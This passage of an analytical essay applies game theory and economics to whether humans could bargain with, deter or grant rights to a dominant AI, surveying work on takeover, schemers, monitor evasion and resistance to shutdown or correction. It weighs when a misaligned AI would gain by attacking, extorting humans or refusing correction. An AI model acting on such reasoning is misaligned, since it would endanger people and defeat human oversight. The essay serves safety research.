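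Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) made a similar objection in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. They argued that the argument from comparative advantage assumes AIs would lack the will or the opportunity to eliminate humans and replace them with a better trading partner. They cite the economic historian Gregory Clark on Britain's working horses, whose number peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924. Clark wrote that there was always some wage at which all the horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

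*On comparative advantage and AGI* cites a decline in horses of about 90% in Europe since 1890 but only 40% globally. Replacement can therefore be slow where machines are scarce or expensive, although horses had no way to bargain for a share of what the machines produced.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people won't be replaced as horses were, because they are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and can specialise in what AIs do less well. When a reader objected that comparative advantage might guarantee people work but not enough to eat, the author agreed that higher wages were not certain. The essay's argument also depends partly on humans owning the AIs and spending the gains on things other humans make. If a dominant AI owned everything and wanted only paperclips, humans would have no money to spend on those things.

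People might still provide something that an AI couldn't easily replace. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* compares humans to bees, which people have a reason to protect because pollination is hard to replace. The comparison works only if humans have a similar role that remains hard to replace as the AI improves. The essay only has to show that at least one human service is worth more than the resources humans use.

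Humans may fare badly even while an AI still finds it worthwhile to trade with them. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a much smarter AI could respect people's property rights and still leave them with almost nothing, for example by manipulating them into bad deals or selling them addictive products. They also describe a more hopeful view, associated with the economist Robin Hanson, in which humanity retires. Young people could band together and take retirees' savings, but they generally don't. Law and custom protect retirees, so this argument doesn't depend on humans continuing to produce anything.

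### Paying an AI that wants nothing from humans

An AI that didn't need human labour might have no reason to rob people, but its factories could still poison them. Thompson suggests that humans could pay such an AI to limit the damage. If pollution harmed humans by 5 units and preventing it cost the AI 2, any payment between 2 and 5 would leave both sides better off. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who showed how people can bargain over such harms when agreements are easy to make and enforce. Thompson adds that the worse the damage, the stronger humanity's incentive to find a way to pay.

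But he defines this AI as indifferent to the resources humans hold, so it isn't clear what they could offer it. Greater damage would also leave them with less to offer when they most needed a deal. If they did have something the AI wanted, and nothing stopped the AI from taking it by force, the AI could take it and go on polluting.

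## Leverage: what humans can obtain from an AI that no longer needs them

Human work protects people from a dominant AI only while machines can't replace it. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni asks what humans could still get as that protection fades. He assumes they can bargain with the AI instead of fighting it, and compares the resulting agreement with life before AI.

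A peaceful agreement can leave humans worse off than if nobody had built the AI, because bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have without an agreement. Suppose human welfare stood at 100 before AI and would fall to 30 without an agreement, perhaps because the AI would outbid people for land and energy. Humans would accept an offer of 40. Neither side would have a reason to break the agreement, but human welfare would be 60 points lower than before AI.

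### What the AI would pay for cooperation

In the model, humans and the AI divide a resource of size 1. The AI's capability, κ, is the amount of whatever it wants that it can make from the whole resource with human help. Without humans it can make only a fraction θ of that, which is its independence. If it took everything and worked alone, it would make κθ. If it left humans a share x and kept their cooperation, it would make κ(1 − x). An AI that gives human welfare no weight therefore prefers to cooperate only when

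x < 1 − θ

An AI that is 70% independent would give up at most 30% of the resource.

The share of the resource humans need depends on how much the AI improves their productivity. If it makes humans' resources m times as productive, they can live as well as before on a share of 1/m. At m = 10 they need a tenth, so exchange fails once θ reaches 0.9. It can fail at a lower θ if human labour and institutions need more than a tenth to keep running. The condition does not depend on the AI's capability, because a more capable AI produces proportionally more both with humans and without them.

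Humans may also be able to threaten the AI. Let g now stand for the output the AI would lose if talks failed, as a fraction of κ. The share humans need must then satisfy

1/m < 1 − θ + g

This resembles the limit in Fearon's model, where humans can get at most 1 − w + c_A. In Mohseni's model, the AI is certain to end up with the resource if talks fail, so humans' leverage comes from how badly the AI would manage without them, not from its chance of losing a war.

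Once θ reaches 1, the only leverage humans have left is g, which shrinks as the AI grows unless the damage humans can do grows just as fast. If humans could always destroy 5 units of output, g would be 0.25 for an AI with κ = 20 but 0.1 for one with κ = 50. At m = 10, the second AI would no longer leave humans as well off as before.

### Why humans may get less than the AI could afford

These conditions show when a good deal for humans is possible, but whether they get it depends on bargaining power. Suppose m is 10, the AI depends on humans completely, and sustaining their labour takes 0.05 of the resource. Mohseni measures human welfare as 1 − e^(−mx), which is 0.63 before AI. If failed talks would halve that to 0.32, an AI with all the bargaining power can offer humans just 0.05 of the resource. They accept because this gives them a welfare of 0.39, which is still much lower than before,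 even though the AI could make nothing without them.

He also solved the model for 16,384 parameter combinations. In 62% of them, some division would have left both sides better off than they would be without each other, but humans got such a division in only 37%. Those percentages depend on the ranges he chose. In another example, with m at 3, the AI gradually becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. Exchange stops keeping humans at their old standard when the AI is about 34% independent, although a deal that would do so remains possible until 67%.

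Competition between AIs would help humans for a while. If two AIs bid for human cooperation and only one can have it, they raise their offers until the winner gains nothing. But no AI will bid more than a share of 1 − θ of the resource, however many take part. At θ = 0.95, that is a twentieth.

In biology, some very unequal partners have stayed together for a long time, but with one controlling the other. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside cells, descend from free-living bacteria, but most of their genes moved to the cell's nucleus, which gave the host control over them. Mohseni also mentions *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do an essential job. Domesticated animals survive largely because people control their breeding. Humans could last as an AI's partners under similar control, but people who hope for mutual dependence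 are usually hoping to avoid being controlled.

### How much the AI would have to care

An AI that no longer needs or fears humans might still leave them enough because it cares about them. In the model, it gives human welfare a weight between 0 and 1 and its own goal the rest. If it holds all the bargaining power, it chooses the division it likes best. It gives humans at least their old standard of living only if, at a share of 1/m, it would still rather give them slightly more than keep the difference. Human welfare rises at a rate of m/e at that point, where e is about 2.718, while the AI's output falls at a rate of κ. The weight on human welfare must therefore be above

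κ / (κ + m/e)

For m = 10, this is about 0.96 at κ = 100 and 0.996 at κ = 1000.

These weights look almost impossibly high next to Christiano's claim that a slight preference would be enough to save people. Much of the difference comes from the units. Mohseni warns that a weight means little by itself, because human welfare in his model never exceeds 1 while the AI's output can reach κ. The condition is easier to interpret as a fraction of the AI's maximum output. The AI must value the difference between the worst and best possible human outcomes at more than e/m of that maximum. This conversion and the last two rows of the table are not in his paper.

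| Capability (κ) | Human productivity (m) | Required weight on human welfare | Required value of human welfare, as a share of the AI's maximum output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.96 | 27% |
| 1000 | 10 | 0.996 | 27% |
| 1000 | 100 | 0.96 | 2.7% |
| 1000 | 1 billion | 0.000003 | 0.0000003% |

Christiano's scenario resembles the last row, where people could live as well as before on a billionth of what the AI controls. Mohseni's examples use a much smaller m, so humans need a substantial part of the resource. He accepts that growth could make human needs easier to satisfy, and that the required weight stays below some limit less than 1 if m rises as fast as κ. But he doubts that m can keep rising, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only up to a point. An AI that expanded through the solar system could also raise m by increasing the total resource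 so much that fixed human needs became a tiny share of it.

His claim that the required weight approaches 1 depends on insatiable goals. He assumes that as the AI becomes more capable, the value to it of another unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to humans living at their old standard. If the value of the AI's goal doesn't grow with capability, the result no longer holds. In his calculations for AIs that were highly independent, strong in bargaining and able to do humans great harm, the median required weight was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 when the goal's value stayed fixed.

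Training might also teach the AI to care about something that only resembles human welfare, such as reported satisfaction. Mohseni shows that this has the same effect as a lower weight. Suppose an AI has a weight of 0.98, but half of what it values as human welfare is a constant that doesn't depend on how resources are divided. It then bargains like an AI with a weight of 0.961. At κ = 100 and m = 10, humans need a weight of 0.965 to keep their old standard, so they would fall slightly short of it.

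### Selection among AIs

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so an AI that cares enough today may not remain typical. Mohseni supposes that variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. A caring variant leaves humans a share of the resources it controls, while a misaligned one leaves them nothing and so grows faster, unless somebody catches and penalises it. Misaligned variants spread from small numbers when

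chance of detection × fraction of resources lost if caught < share that caring variants leave to humans

If caring variants leave humans a tenth of their resources, and a misaligned variant loses half of its resources when caught, then misaligned variants must be caught at least 20% of the time to cancel what they gain by leaving humans nothing. If caring variants leave humans more, that gain is larger, so policing has to be stronger.

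The danger grows if AIs police each other. Suppose the chance of detection is 90% when all the AIs are aligned, and falls in proportion as misaligned ones replace them. With the same penalty and the same share for humans, misaligned variants die out if they make up less than about 78% of the population and take over if they make up more. Misaligned AIs could therefore take over a population that looked stable after one large failure, such as a flawed update to most of the monitors.

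In a simulation where detection gets worse as AIs become more capable, average human welfare falls below its old level at a capability of roughly 180 if the mix of variants stays fixed. This happens at about 110 with slow selection, 30 with medium selection and 7 with fast selection, though good monitoring delays it.

Mohseni uses "sanction" broadly, to include developers retiring a model and customers abandoning it. Selection by developers might favour caring AIs, as selection by breeders favours docile animals. The result depends on whether the variants that keep the most resources are the ones that spread, which seems more likely once AIs control their own copying.

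One generous AI might not be enough either. When several AIs care about humans, each benefits if another provides for humans, so an AI gives something only after every AI that cares more has given all it has. The generous AIs then grow more slowly than the others. Mohseni proves that if any AI with resources falls short of the required weight, the human share eventually drops to or below the level that maintains the old standard.

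### Leverage that belongs to only some humans

Humans also compete with each other. If several identical groups can supply the labour or chips that an AI needs, each has a reason to undercut the rest, until the winning group is no better off than it would be without a deal, however much the AI depends on the supply. The groups could avoid this by acting as one seller, or by controlling something that nobody else can provide.

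Chip factories might be such a chokepoint, which is one reason people propose governing AI by controlling computing. In Mohseni's example, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. This elite stays better off than before until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI puts no weight on its welfare. For everyone else to stay better off, the AI must put a weight of 0.81 on their welfare when θ is only 0.5, and 0.96 when θ is 0.9. Average human welfare could therefore rise while most people became worse off.

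But much of that gap comes from the example itself, where he gives the majority less bargaining power and more to lose if talks fail. If both were set at the elite's levels, the majority would need no care from the AI at θ = 0.5. He argues that the majority is weaker because ordinary people are easier to replace, and he cites research showing that states which depend little on taxing their citizens tend to be less accountable to them. Control of computing could restrain an AI without protecting most people from the humans who have that control.

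### Can a weak side deter a strong one?

Once humans contribute nothing, the outcome depends on how much harm they could do to the AI, which Mohseni takes as given. The model in Hirshleifer's *The Paradox of Power* (1991) helps explain when a weak side can do enough harm. Hirshleifer argued that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have more reason to fight, so they put a larger share of their resources into fighting.

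Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, an implementation of the model in code, sets out the equations. Each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and their fighting efforts, F_A for the AI and F_H for humans, determine how they divide it. Humans get

F_H^n / (F_A^n + F_H^n)

of the pool, where n measures how decisive fighting is. If one side fights twice as hard as the other, it gets twice as much of the pool at n = 1 and 16 times as much at n = 4.

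The calculations below use the simplest version, in which the pool is the sum of what the two sides produce. Each unit that either side moves from production to fighting shrinks the pool by one unit. Since both sides face the same trade-off, they put equal resources into fighting and split the pool in half, even if one started with more. This holds until the richer side has (2 + n)/n times the poorer side's resources, which is three times at n = 1 and one and a half times at n = 4.

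Beyond that ratio, the poorer side can't match the richer one even if it puts everything into fighting. Suppose the AI has 99 units of resources and humans have 1. If the two sides left each other alone, humans would produce 1 unit.

| Decisiveness (n) | Units the AI puts into fighting | Humans' share of the pool | Units humans end up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10% | 9.0 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 3.0% | 2.8 |
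| 3 | 4.1 | 1.4% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 0.9% | 0.8 |

At n = 1, humans get nine times as much as they would have produced alone. The AI could reduce this amount, but it would have to divert production worth more to it than what it would save. Once n passes about 3.6, humans do worse than if both sides had kept to themselves. This agrees with Hirshleifer's conclusion that the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the model with people in a laboratory and found support for the paradox.

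A dominant AI would probably also fight more effectively than humans with each unit it used. If its effort counted a hundred times as much as human effort, humans would end up with slightly less than 1 unit even at n = 1. Assuming a common pool also overstates what humans could get, because it exposes everything the AI makes to capture. Humans might be able to sabotage power stations on Earth, but they would have much more trouble reaching factories in the asteroid belt.

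Humans would also have to survive while they fought. Hausken (2006) explains in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* that the balance in a later version of Hirshleifer's model breaks down when fighting is too decisive or when incomes fall below a required minimum. Hausken finds that the balance can survive more decisive fighting once the model includes the difficulty of getting individuals to contribute to their group's effort. Billions of humans would certainly have that difficulty, but a single AI, or many copies acting as one, might not.

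*A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* analyses a related model in which victory depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of their ratio. Its four possible outcomes are peace, submission, insurgency and war. Submission and insurgency seem the most relevant to a dominant AI. In an insurgency, the stronger side can't fully subdue the weaker one. The paper finds that better weapons often drive conflict and less often end it, so humans wouldn't necessarily move smoothly from war to submission as an AI advanced.

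### A deterrent that survives the first strike

Deterrence depends on the harm humans could still do after a surprise attack, so that is what g has to measure. Suppose humans can normally cut the AI's output by 20% for good, and the AI leaves them 10% of the resource. The AI seems to lose by attacking, because it would keep 80% of its output instead of 90%. But if a surprise attack would destroy most of the humans' weapons and leave them able to cut output by only 5%, the AI would keep 95% and gain by attacking, even though the deterrent looks twice as large as it needs to be.

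Mohseni recommends keeping the ability to harm AI, since this is the only leverage left once AI no longer depends on humans. But that ability could also provoke the AI to attack. A weapon that could destroy the AI's data centres in retaliation could also destroy them without warning, which raises the risk h in Saklakov's model of fear. Humans would be safer with a deterrent that was hard to destroy but too slow or limited to disarm the AI by surprise. Nobody knows whether such a deterrent is possible against an AI that is better than humans at finding hidden weapons.

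Deterrence also uses up resources. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) models states that repeatedly choose how much to arm. As the balance moves from extremely favouring defence to extremely favouring attack, the model switches from an equilibrium with only peace to one with only war. Even while peace lasts, both states become poorer as attack becomes easier, because they must spend more on arms to deter each other. If humans need a tenth of the resource to live as well as before, they need a fifth once they must put another tenth into deterrence.

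The weaker side in a human war can sometimes avoid decisive battles and outlast its opponent. An article from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences describes such a side as one that "converts survival into time and time into leverage." This works if the stronger side tires of the fight. An AI whose industry is growing would probably find the war easier to sustain each year, so delay would reduce humans' leverage.

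### Costs imposed by other AIs

Rival AIs might deter an attack that humans could not. They wouldn't need to care about people, since a war with humans might weaken the attacker and give its rivals an opportunity. Suppose two equally strong AIs are competing, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to its strength raised to the tenth power (Hirshleifer's formula with n = 10). If fighting humans would reduce one AI's strength by 2%, its chance of beating its rival would fall from 50% to about 45%. The attacker would therefore be risking much more than the damage humans could do.

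The same competition could make an attack more attractive. If seizing human resources would leave the AI 3% stronger overall, its chance of beating its rival would rise to about 57%. Rivalry magnifies any gain or loss from an attack, so it protects humans only if they have little worth taking or can do enough damage.

Other AIs could also punish an attacker deliberately, as police would, which would raise g in Mohseni's model. But he points out that an AI enforcing rules on behalf of humans would need a reason to do so after humans had lost their own leverage. If it does so because it cares about humans, their safety again depends on an AI's values.

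### An AI that fears its own creations

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2017; working paper 2018, published in *AI & Society* 2026) argues that an AI might hold back from seeking power because it would have to create something even more dangerous to get it. The paper starts with an economy in which the strong can take everything from the weak without losing anything. If the strongest agent is an AI that always wants more paperclips, it takes all the resources.

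But his AI starts with no power over anyone. It first has to take resources from the weakest people, then use those resources to gain power over stronger people. If each step gains more resources than it uses, the AI continues until nobody can resist it.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs that specialise in particular tasks, and that gaining power requires its own specialist. The paperclip AI then faces the same problem as the humans who built it. A specialist that wanted power would become stronger than the paperclip AI and take its resources too, leaving none for paperclips, so the paperclip AI does better not to build one. It can still build research AIs, which cannot take anything and have the same reason not to build a power-seeking AI. All these AIs would have to get resources through voluntary trade.

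This conclusion depends on the specialist being certain to betray its maker. Suppose the paperclip AI could make 10 paperclips by trading, 1,000 with an obedient specialist and none with a disobedient one. It would build the specialist if the chance of obedience were above 1%. Gans considers whether an AI might be better than humans at controlling what it builds, and replies that even a specialist with the right instructions could never be sure its job was finished, so it would refuse to switch itself off and would keep using resources to gain power. That gives the paperclip AI a reason to expect some loss, but not necessarily the loss of everything.

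Gans is more concerned about an AI that could learn to gain power by itself while keeping its original goals. No second AI would threaten it, so his earlier result, in which the AI takes everything, would apply again. He says his paper can't settle whether such an AI is possible, and he doesn't present the paper as a reason for complacency.

Even if Gans's assumptions are right, they restrain an AI only until it can defeat humans, because after that it doesn't need to build a stronger AI to do so. A human could also build the power-seeking AI that the paperclip AI refuses to build. In VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans says the greater risk may be that someone does this and the AI succeeds in acquiring power.

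He also claims that an AI that obtains everything through voluntary trade can't make humans worse off. Such trade could still harm people who aren't party to it. If an AI buys farmland to build data centres, the landowner gains, but the tenant who worked there may lose a livelihood and everyone else may pay more for food.

### Would an AI that needs nothing leave humans alone?

Bidding for farmland also matters to Barnett's argument that AIs would have little reason to harm humans who no longer stood in their way. Mohseni accepts this if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything humans have. Humans would then keep their pre-AI standard of living even if talks failed and they had no leverage, though the relationship would no longer benefit both sides.

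His formula hides this possibility, because it assumes the AI gets the whole resource if talks fail, even when humans also keep something. The calculation is easy to adjust. Let y be the share that humans would still hold after talks failed. The AI would then agree to leave them any share below

1 − θ + g + θy

For a fully independent AI that humans can't hurt, this is just y, so bargaining gets humans nothing beyond what the AI would have left them anyway.

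How well they could live on that share depends on whether they kept the technology the AI had given them. If they did, a share of 1/m would maintain their old standard of living, so at m = 10 they could lose nine tenths of the resource without being worse off. If they went back to their old productivity, they would need all of it to maintain that standard. By Mohseni's measure, losing a tenth would then reduce human welfare by about 6%, and losing half would reduce it by 38%. Being left alone would be much safer for people who could run farms, factories and hospitals without the AI's help.

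It is less clear why y would be large if the AI had an insatiable goal. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who is optimistic about human jobs but makes an exception if energy can be turned into more computing, because letting people starve might then be profitable. Prices alone could cause this, without an attack.

Some people may want to keep the ability to correct the AI, as well as being left in comfort. An AI that ignores them would take that ability away. Mohseni shows that even an AI with a bounded goal must care about humans to some degree before it will accept correction, because correction might stop it from achieving that goal. In one illustrative case, humans give control a weight of 0.2 and would use it to correct the AI half the time, and the AI has achieved 80% of the most its goal could be worth. An AI with all the bargaining power then accepts correction only if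 its weight on human welfare is at least 0.67. If humans would correct it only a tenth of the time, a weight of 0.29 is enough, so better oversight requires an AI that cares more about human welfare.

An AI that left humans alone because it had no use for their land could also change its plans. If it had a 1% chance each year of finding a use for what they held, it would leave them alone for about a century on average. With θ at 1 and g at 0, humans would have nothing to withhold from it once it found that use.

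## Accommodation: legal rights, payments and promises that bind

Humans lose leverage over an AI as it comes to need them less, so any bargain that relies on that leverage has to be made early. Several writers therefore propose that, before AIs become dominant, humans make peace more attractive to them than attack. The most detailed proposal, Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), is to let AIs legally own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them, as companies already can. The argument requires only that AIs pursue goals and respond to incentives, not that they can suffer.

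### The game without rights

Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that built it. The company has good reason to switch off or retrain a misaligned AI, because one that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth less than a replacement that shares 80%. The company gets the benefit of the replacement, but everyone bears the risk that the AI fights back. An AI that foresees being switched off or retrained has a reason to act before the company does.

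Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and the AI each choose once whether to attack or ignore the other. A human attack here includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

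The result depends on victory being worth more than peace. If each side relied on the other so heavily that victory was worth only 2,500, neither would attack an opponent it expected to be peaceful. But the dependence has to be mutual, because if victory were still worth 5,000 to the AI, it would attack whatever humans did, and humans who foresaw this would attack too. That could happen as the AI came to rely less on humans.

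Salib and Goldstein argue that threats of punishment wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has nothing left to lose. They also doubt that a simple ban on deleting AIs or changing their goals would be enough, because humans could still make the AI work almost entirely for them. In their example, an AI that obeys under these conditions gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from mutual war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But this peace lasts only while humans exploit the AI. If they stopped and left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking.

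The arrangement is also fragile. The AI must get more than 1,000 to obey, and humans must get more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division satisfies both sides. The AI also has reason to doubt that humans would keep the ban in place, since whatever it gains from the ban, they lose.

### Many small trades

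Humans and AIs can't prevent war just by signing a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Ordinary contracts are easier to enforce. For example, if an AI agreed to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, a court could make either side pay damages for cheating.

Salib and Goldstein suppose that each trade is worth 3 to each side. A successful attack would bring far more, but only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than the attack would have brought. Fines can also deter AIs that own property, because they have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep secrets, because these could shift power quickly or hide it.

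The figure of 1,667 ignores discounting. They say in a footnote that discounting would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but it can also mean that no number of trades is enough. If d is the discount factor from one trade to the next, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − d), which is above 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. At d = 0.99, it is worth 300. How patient the AI must be depends on how often it trades. With one trade a day, it would have to value a gain a year away at more than 80% of the same gain today. With hundreds of trades a day, it could be far less patient.

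The model also ends when one side wins, but a victorious AI could go on producing. Suppose it earned 2 per period by itself, on top of the 5,000 from winning. Trade would then give it 1 more per period than it would earn alone, and it would prefer trade only if d were above 0.9998. If it could earn 3 or more per period by itself, it would never prefer trade, however patient it was.

Even when trade is better for both sides, each still does best to attack if it expects the other to. Suppose each side must choose once and for all between trade and attack, and lasting trade is worth 6,000 to the AI. The AI should trade only if it thinks humans are more than 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 5,100, it needs to be about 91% sure, and if trade is worth 10,000, only about 17%. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help create this confidence, because humans would signal by granting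 AIs rights that they expected to gain more from trade than from war.

### When humans have nothing left to sell

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of roughly human-level ability, give or take a wide margin. They set aside systems that could reliably overpower humanity. Such systems "may simply not need anything from humans" and might risk nothing by attacking. They accept that the rights they propose for AIs would no longer protect people once humans had nothing to offer.

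Salib and Goldstein think that point could be a long way off. Selling resources to the AI would keep the peace only until the resources were handed over, but comparative advantage might keep human work useful for longer, provided people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. An AI with too few computer chips, for example, could pay people in energy or medicine to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable tasks. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein also mention a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources the AI wanted if it took over. This could make an attack less attractive without any trade, provided the AI couldn't disable the system first.

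If both sides know when trade will end, peace may break down long before then. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation in their model requires that the number of rounds not be fixed. Suppose instead that both sides know human work will become useless after 1,000 more trades. An AI that cares equally about all periods does best to make every trade, gaining 3,000, and then attack, gaining another 5,000. Humans who expect this have a reason to attack first, and the AI has a reason to attack before they do. If nobody knows the date, trade may continue for years, but humans could learn little from a long peace about what the AI will do once it no longer needs them.

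Trade might still prevent an early war. In the two-period example of a rising AI, humans attack because fighting is worth 1.2 to them and peace at most 1.04. If trade with the AI were worth more than 0.16 to them in the first period, they would keep the peace, even though they would still get at most 0.04 of the resource in the second.

### Barnett's case for freedom

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett supports giving AIs legal rights of this kind. He expects that the first AIs with goals of their own will be too weak to take over and that humans will be able to change them or shut them down. Such an AI might try to escape or ask for freedom. If humans always refuse, Barnett argues, they will have to keep outwitting increasingly capable AIs that have strong reasons to hide what they want.

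Barnett's example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it steals or commits fraud, humans may imprison or deactivate it, and then it gets no paperclips. If it can own property, it can earn money and buy them. It is still just as misaligned, but it can expect more paperclips if it obeys the law. Barnett makes an exception for AIs that value stealing for its own sake, which he expects to be rare, and he would keep some controls on AIs. He also thinks the policy would do little harm if alignment turned out to be easy, because aligned AIs could donate their income to people.

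Byrnes replied that whatever rules humans set, a capable misaligned AI will look for ways to gain by breaking them. In his example, an AI could double its wealth if a pandemic killed the humans it works with, and it has a 40% chance of getting caught if it starts one. Even if it lost everything when caught, it would end up with 1.2 times its present wealth on average. Owning property doesn't remove the temptation, because the possible gain grows along with the possible loss as the AI gets richer.

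Barnett appealed to Fearon's argument that both sides should be able to find a settlement they prefer to conflict. Byrnes answered that this settlement would be extortion. Humans would pay an AI not to release a pandemic, and minutes later the same AI or another one could demand far more. An AI might also be able to start a pandemic secretly but not to threaten one in public, in which case there would be no negotiation. In the long run, Byrnes expects selfish AIs to join together in threatening humans. As war became less risky for them and humans had less to offer, the AIs might eventually offer people a painless death if they didn't resist, which would still count as a settlement both sides preferred to war.

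Suppose an AI threatens to start a pandemic that would destroy half of what humans own unless they give it 40%. Humans do better to pay if this is the last demand. But if they pay five times, each time giving up 40% of what they have left, they will have less than 8% of their original wealth, much less than a single pandemic would have left them. If they expect more demands, they have good reason to refuse the first. Paying helps only if the AI can credibly promise to stop, so it doesn't solve the commitment problem.

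Barnett accepts that extortion could happen but doubts that it would leave humans worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much wealth. He would be satisfied with a comfortable retirement. If AIs made people ten times richer, humans could pay 40% of their remaining wealth four times and still have more than they started with. A fifth payment would leave them poorer than before AI. Barnett's argument therefore needs some limit on how often AIs can make demands, and economic growth doesn't provide one.

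The two also disagree about why people obey rules. Byrnes thinks almost everyone has an innate wish to fit in with their culture, which helps explain why most police officers and judges aren't corrupt. If nearly every AI lacked this wish, people would have to worry much more about who had access to weapons and money. Barnett thinks humans developed their norms through trial and error because cheating usually failed, and that AIs facing similar problems would adopt similar norms. He says many students cheat with ChatGPT because it works, and he expects schools to respond with stricter rules, such as supervised work. The example supports his view that incentives matter, but schools can change those incentives because they have power over students, which humans would not have over a dominant AI.

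Another commenter pointed out that companies and governments can be ruthless too, yet institutions often get them to behave well. Byrnes replied that humans, who need breathable air like everyone else, still run these organizations. He also expects many copies of one AI to work together far better than people in a bureaucracy do. Companies also often lobby to weaken the rules they must follow. If AIs did the same, humans might keep their property rights but suffer from pollution or lose much of their income to taxes.

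### Paying AIs to come forward

Humans could also make narrower deals than these. *Making deals with early schemers*, a LessWrong post from June 2025, describes one. A schemer is an AI that pretends to be aligned while it waits for a chance to pursue its own goals. While the AI is still weak, humans could promise to pay it later if it admits to scheming or helps them make other AIs safer. The AI would do its part first, so humans wouldn't have to trust it to keep a promise after it became powerful.

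A simple calculation, which doesn't come from that post, shows when an AI might accept. Suppose the AI has a chance s of taking over if it keeps pretending, and gets nothing if it fails. Humans offer it a share r of all resources, and it puts the chance that they will really pay at t. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it accepts when

t × r > s

If s is 1% and t is 50%, the AI would want more than 2% of everything. If s is 30% and t is still 50%, it would want more than 60%, which humans would probably refuse.

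An AI that a small payment would satisfy completely gains as much from the payment as from ruling the world, so it accepts whenever t, the chance that humans pay, is greater than s, the chance that a takeover succeeds. This is a strong reason to prefer the kind of AI that *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* discusses. But as an AI approaches dominance, s approaches 1, and even an easily satisfied AI would need to be almost certain that humans would pay.

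AIs currently have little reason to be that confident. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI can't enforce a contract under present law, and that its owner can take whatever it earns. Contract and property rights would raise t by making human promises more reliable, but they wouldn't stop an AI from breaking its own promises once it was stronger than the courts.

### Who would enforce the law?

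Robin Hanson's hope that humanity could retire depends on law rather than shared values. He thinks a law that everyone accepts matters most, as Mohseni describes in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*.

Mohseni's point about AI police applies here too, since an AI that enforced the law for humans would need a reason to do so after humans had lost their leverage. It could have such a reason without caring about humans, just as a bank guard protects strangers' savings because the bank pays him. A dominant AI might respect human property to protect its reputation, to preserve a legal system it relied on, or because it was disposed to keep promises.

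Reputation could matter if the AI still needed to deal with other AIs. Suppose it could gain 50 by seizing human property, and it earns 100 per period from deals with other AIs. If the seizure reduced their trust and cut this income by 1%, the AI would lose a total of 99 at a discount factor of d = 0.99, so it would do better to keep its word. If its income fell by only 0.4%, it would lose about 40 and gain overall by breaking its promise.

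The fall could easily be that small. Other AIs might conclude that the AI cheats only those who can't retaliate, and that they are safe. They might even help with the seizure and take a share. And an AI that dominated the other AIs as well as humans wouldn't need anyone's trust.

AIs might instead worry that robbing humans would weaken the laws that protect AIs' own property. Suppose AIs own everything that humans don't. They do better to leave human property alone if the chance of losing everything in the disorder caused by seizing it is greater than the share humans own. If humans own 40%, that chance has to be above 40%, but if they own 1%, it only has to be above 1%. Hanson's retirees would therefore be safest once AIs had made the economy so large that human property was a tiny part of it. Sparing humans might take few of AIs' resources for much the same reason.

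But AIs might be able to take human property without creating disorder, by passing a law that removed rights only from humans and left every contract between AIs in force. Salib and Goldstein observe that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure property even though they can't vote, because a government that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of dealing with them. Humans with nothing left to trade wouldn't have this protection. Mixing human and AI property, for example in jointly owned companies, might make it harder to take property only from humans, though an AI could probably still tell the owners apart.

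Humans also can't assume that AI police and judges would defend the old rules. Byrnes argues that when nobody follows norms for their own sake, the people designing the rules must treat the enforcers as possible cheats, along with any large group that would gain by changing the system together. AIs that could divide human property among themselves would be such a group. So Mohseni's objection holds unless the AIs would lose more by excluding humans from the law than they would gain by taking human property.

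### An AI that keeps its promises

An AI with a strong enough aversion to breaking promises would keep its bargain even if nobody could punish it. Like an aversion to harming people, this aversion could persist after the AI became dominant, and it might not need to be strong if humans held only a tiny share of the available resources. The AI would only have to care about keeping its agreements, not about how well people lived. This might be easier to instil than care for human welfare, but instilling it would still be an alignment problem.

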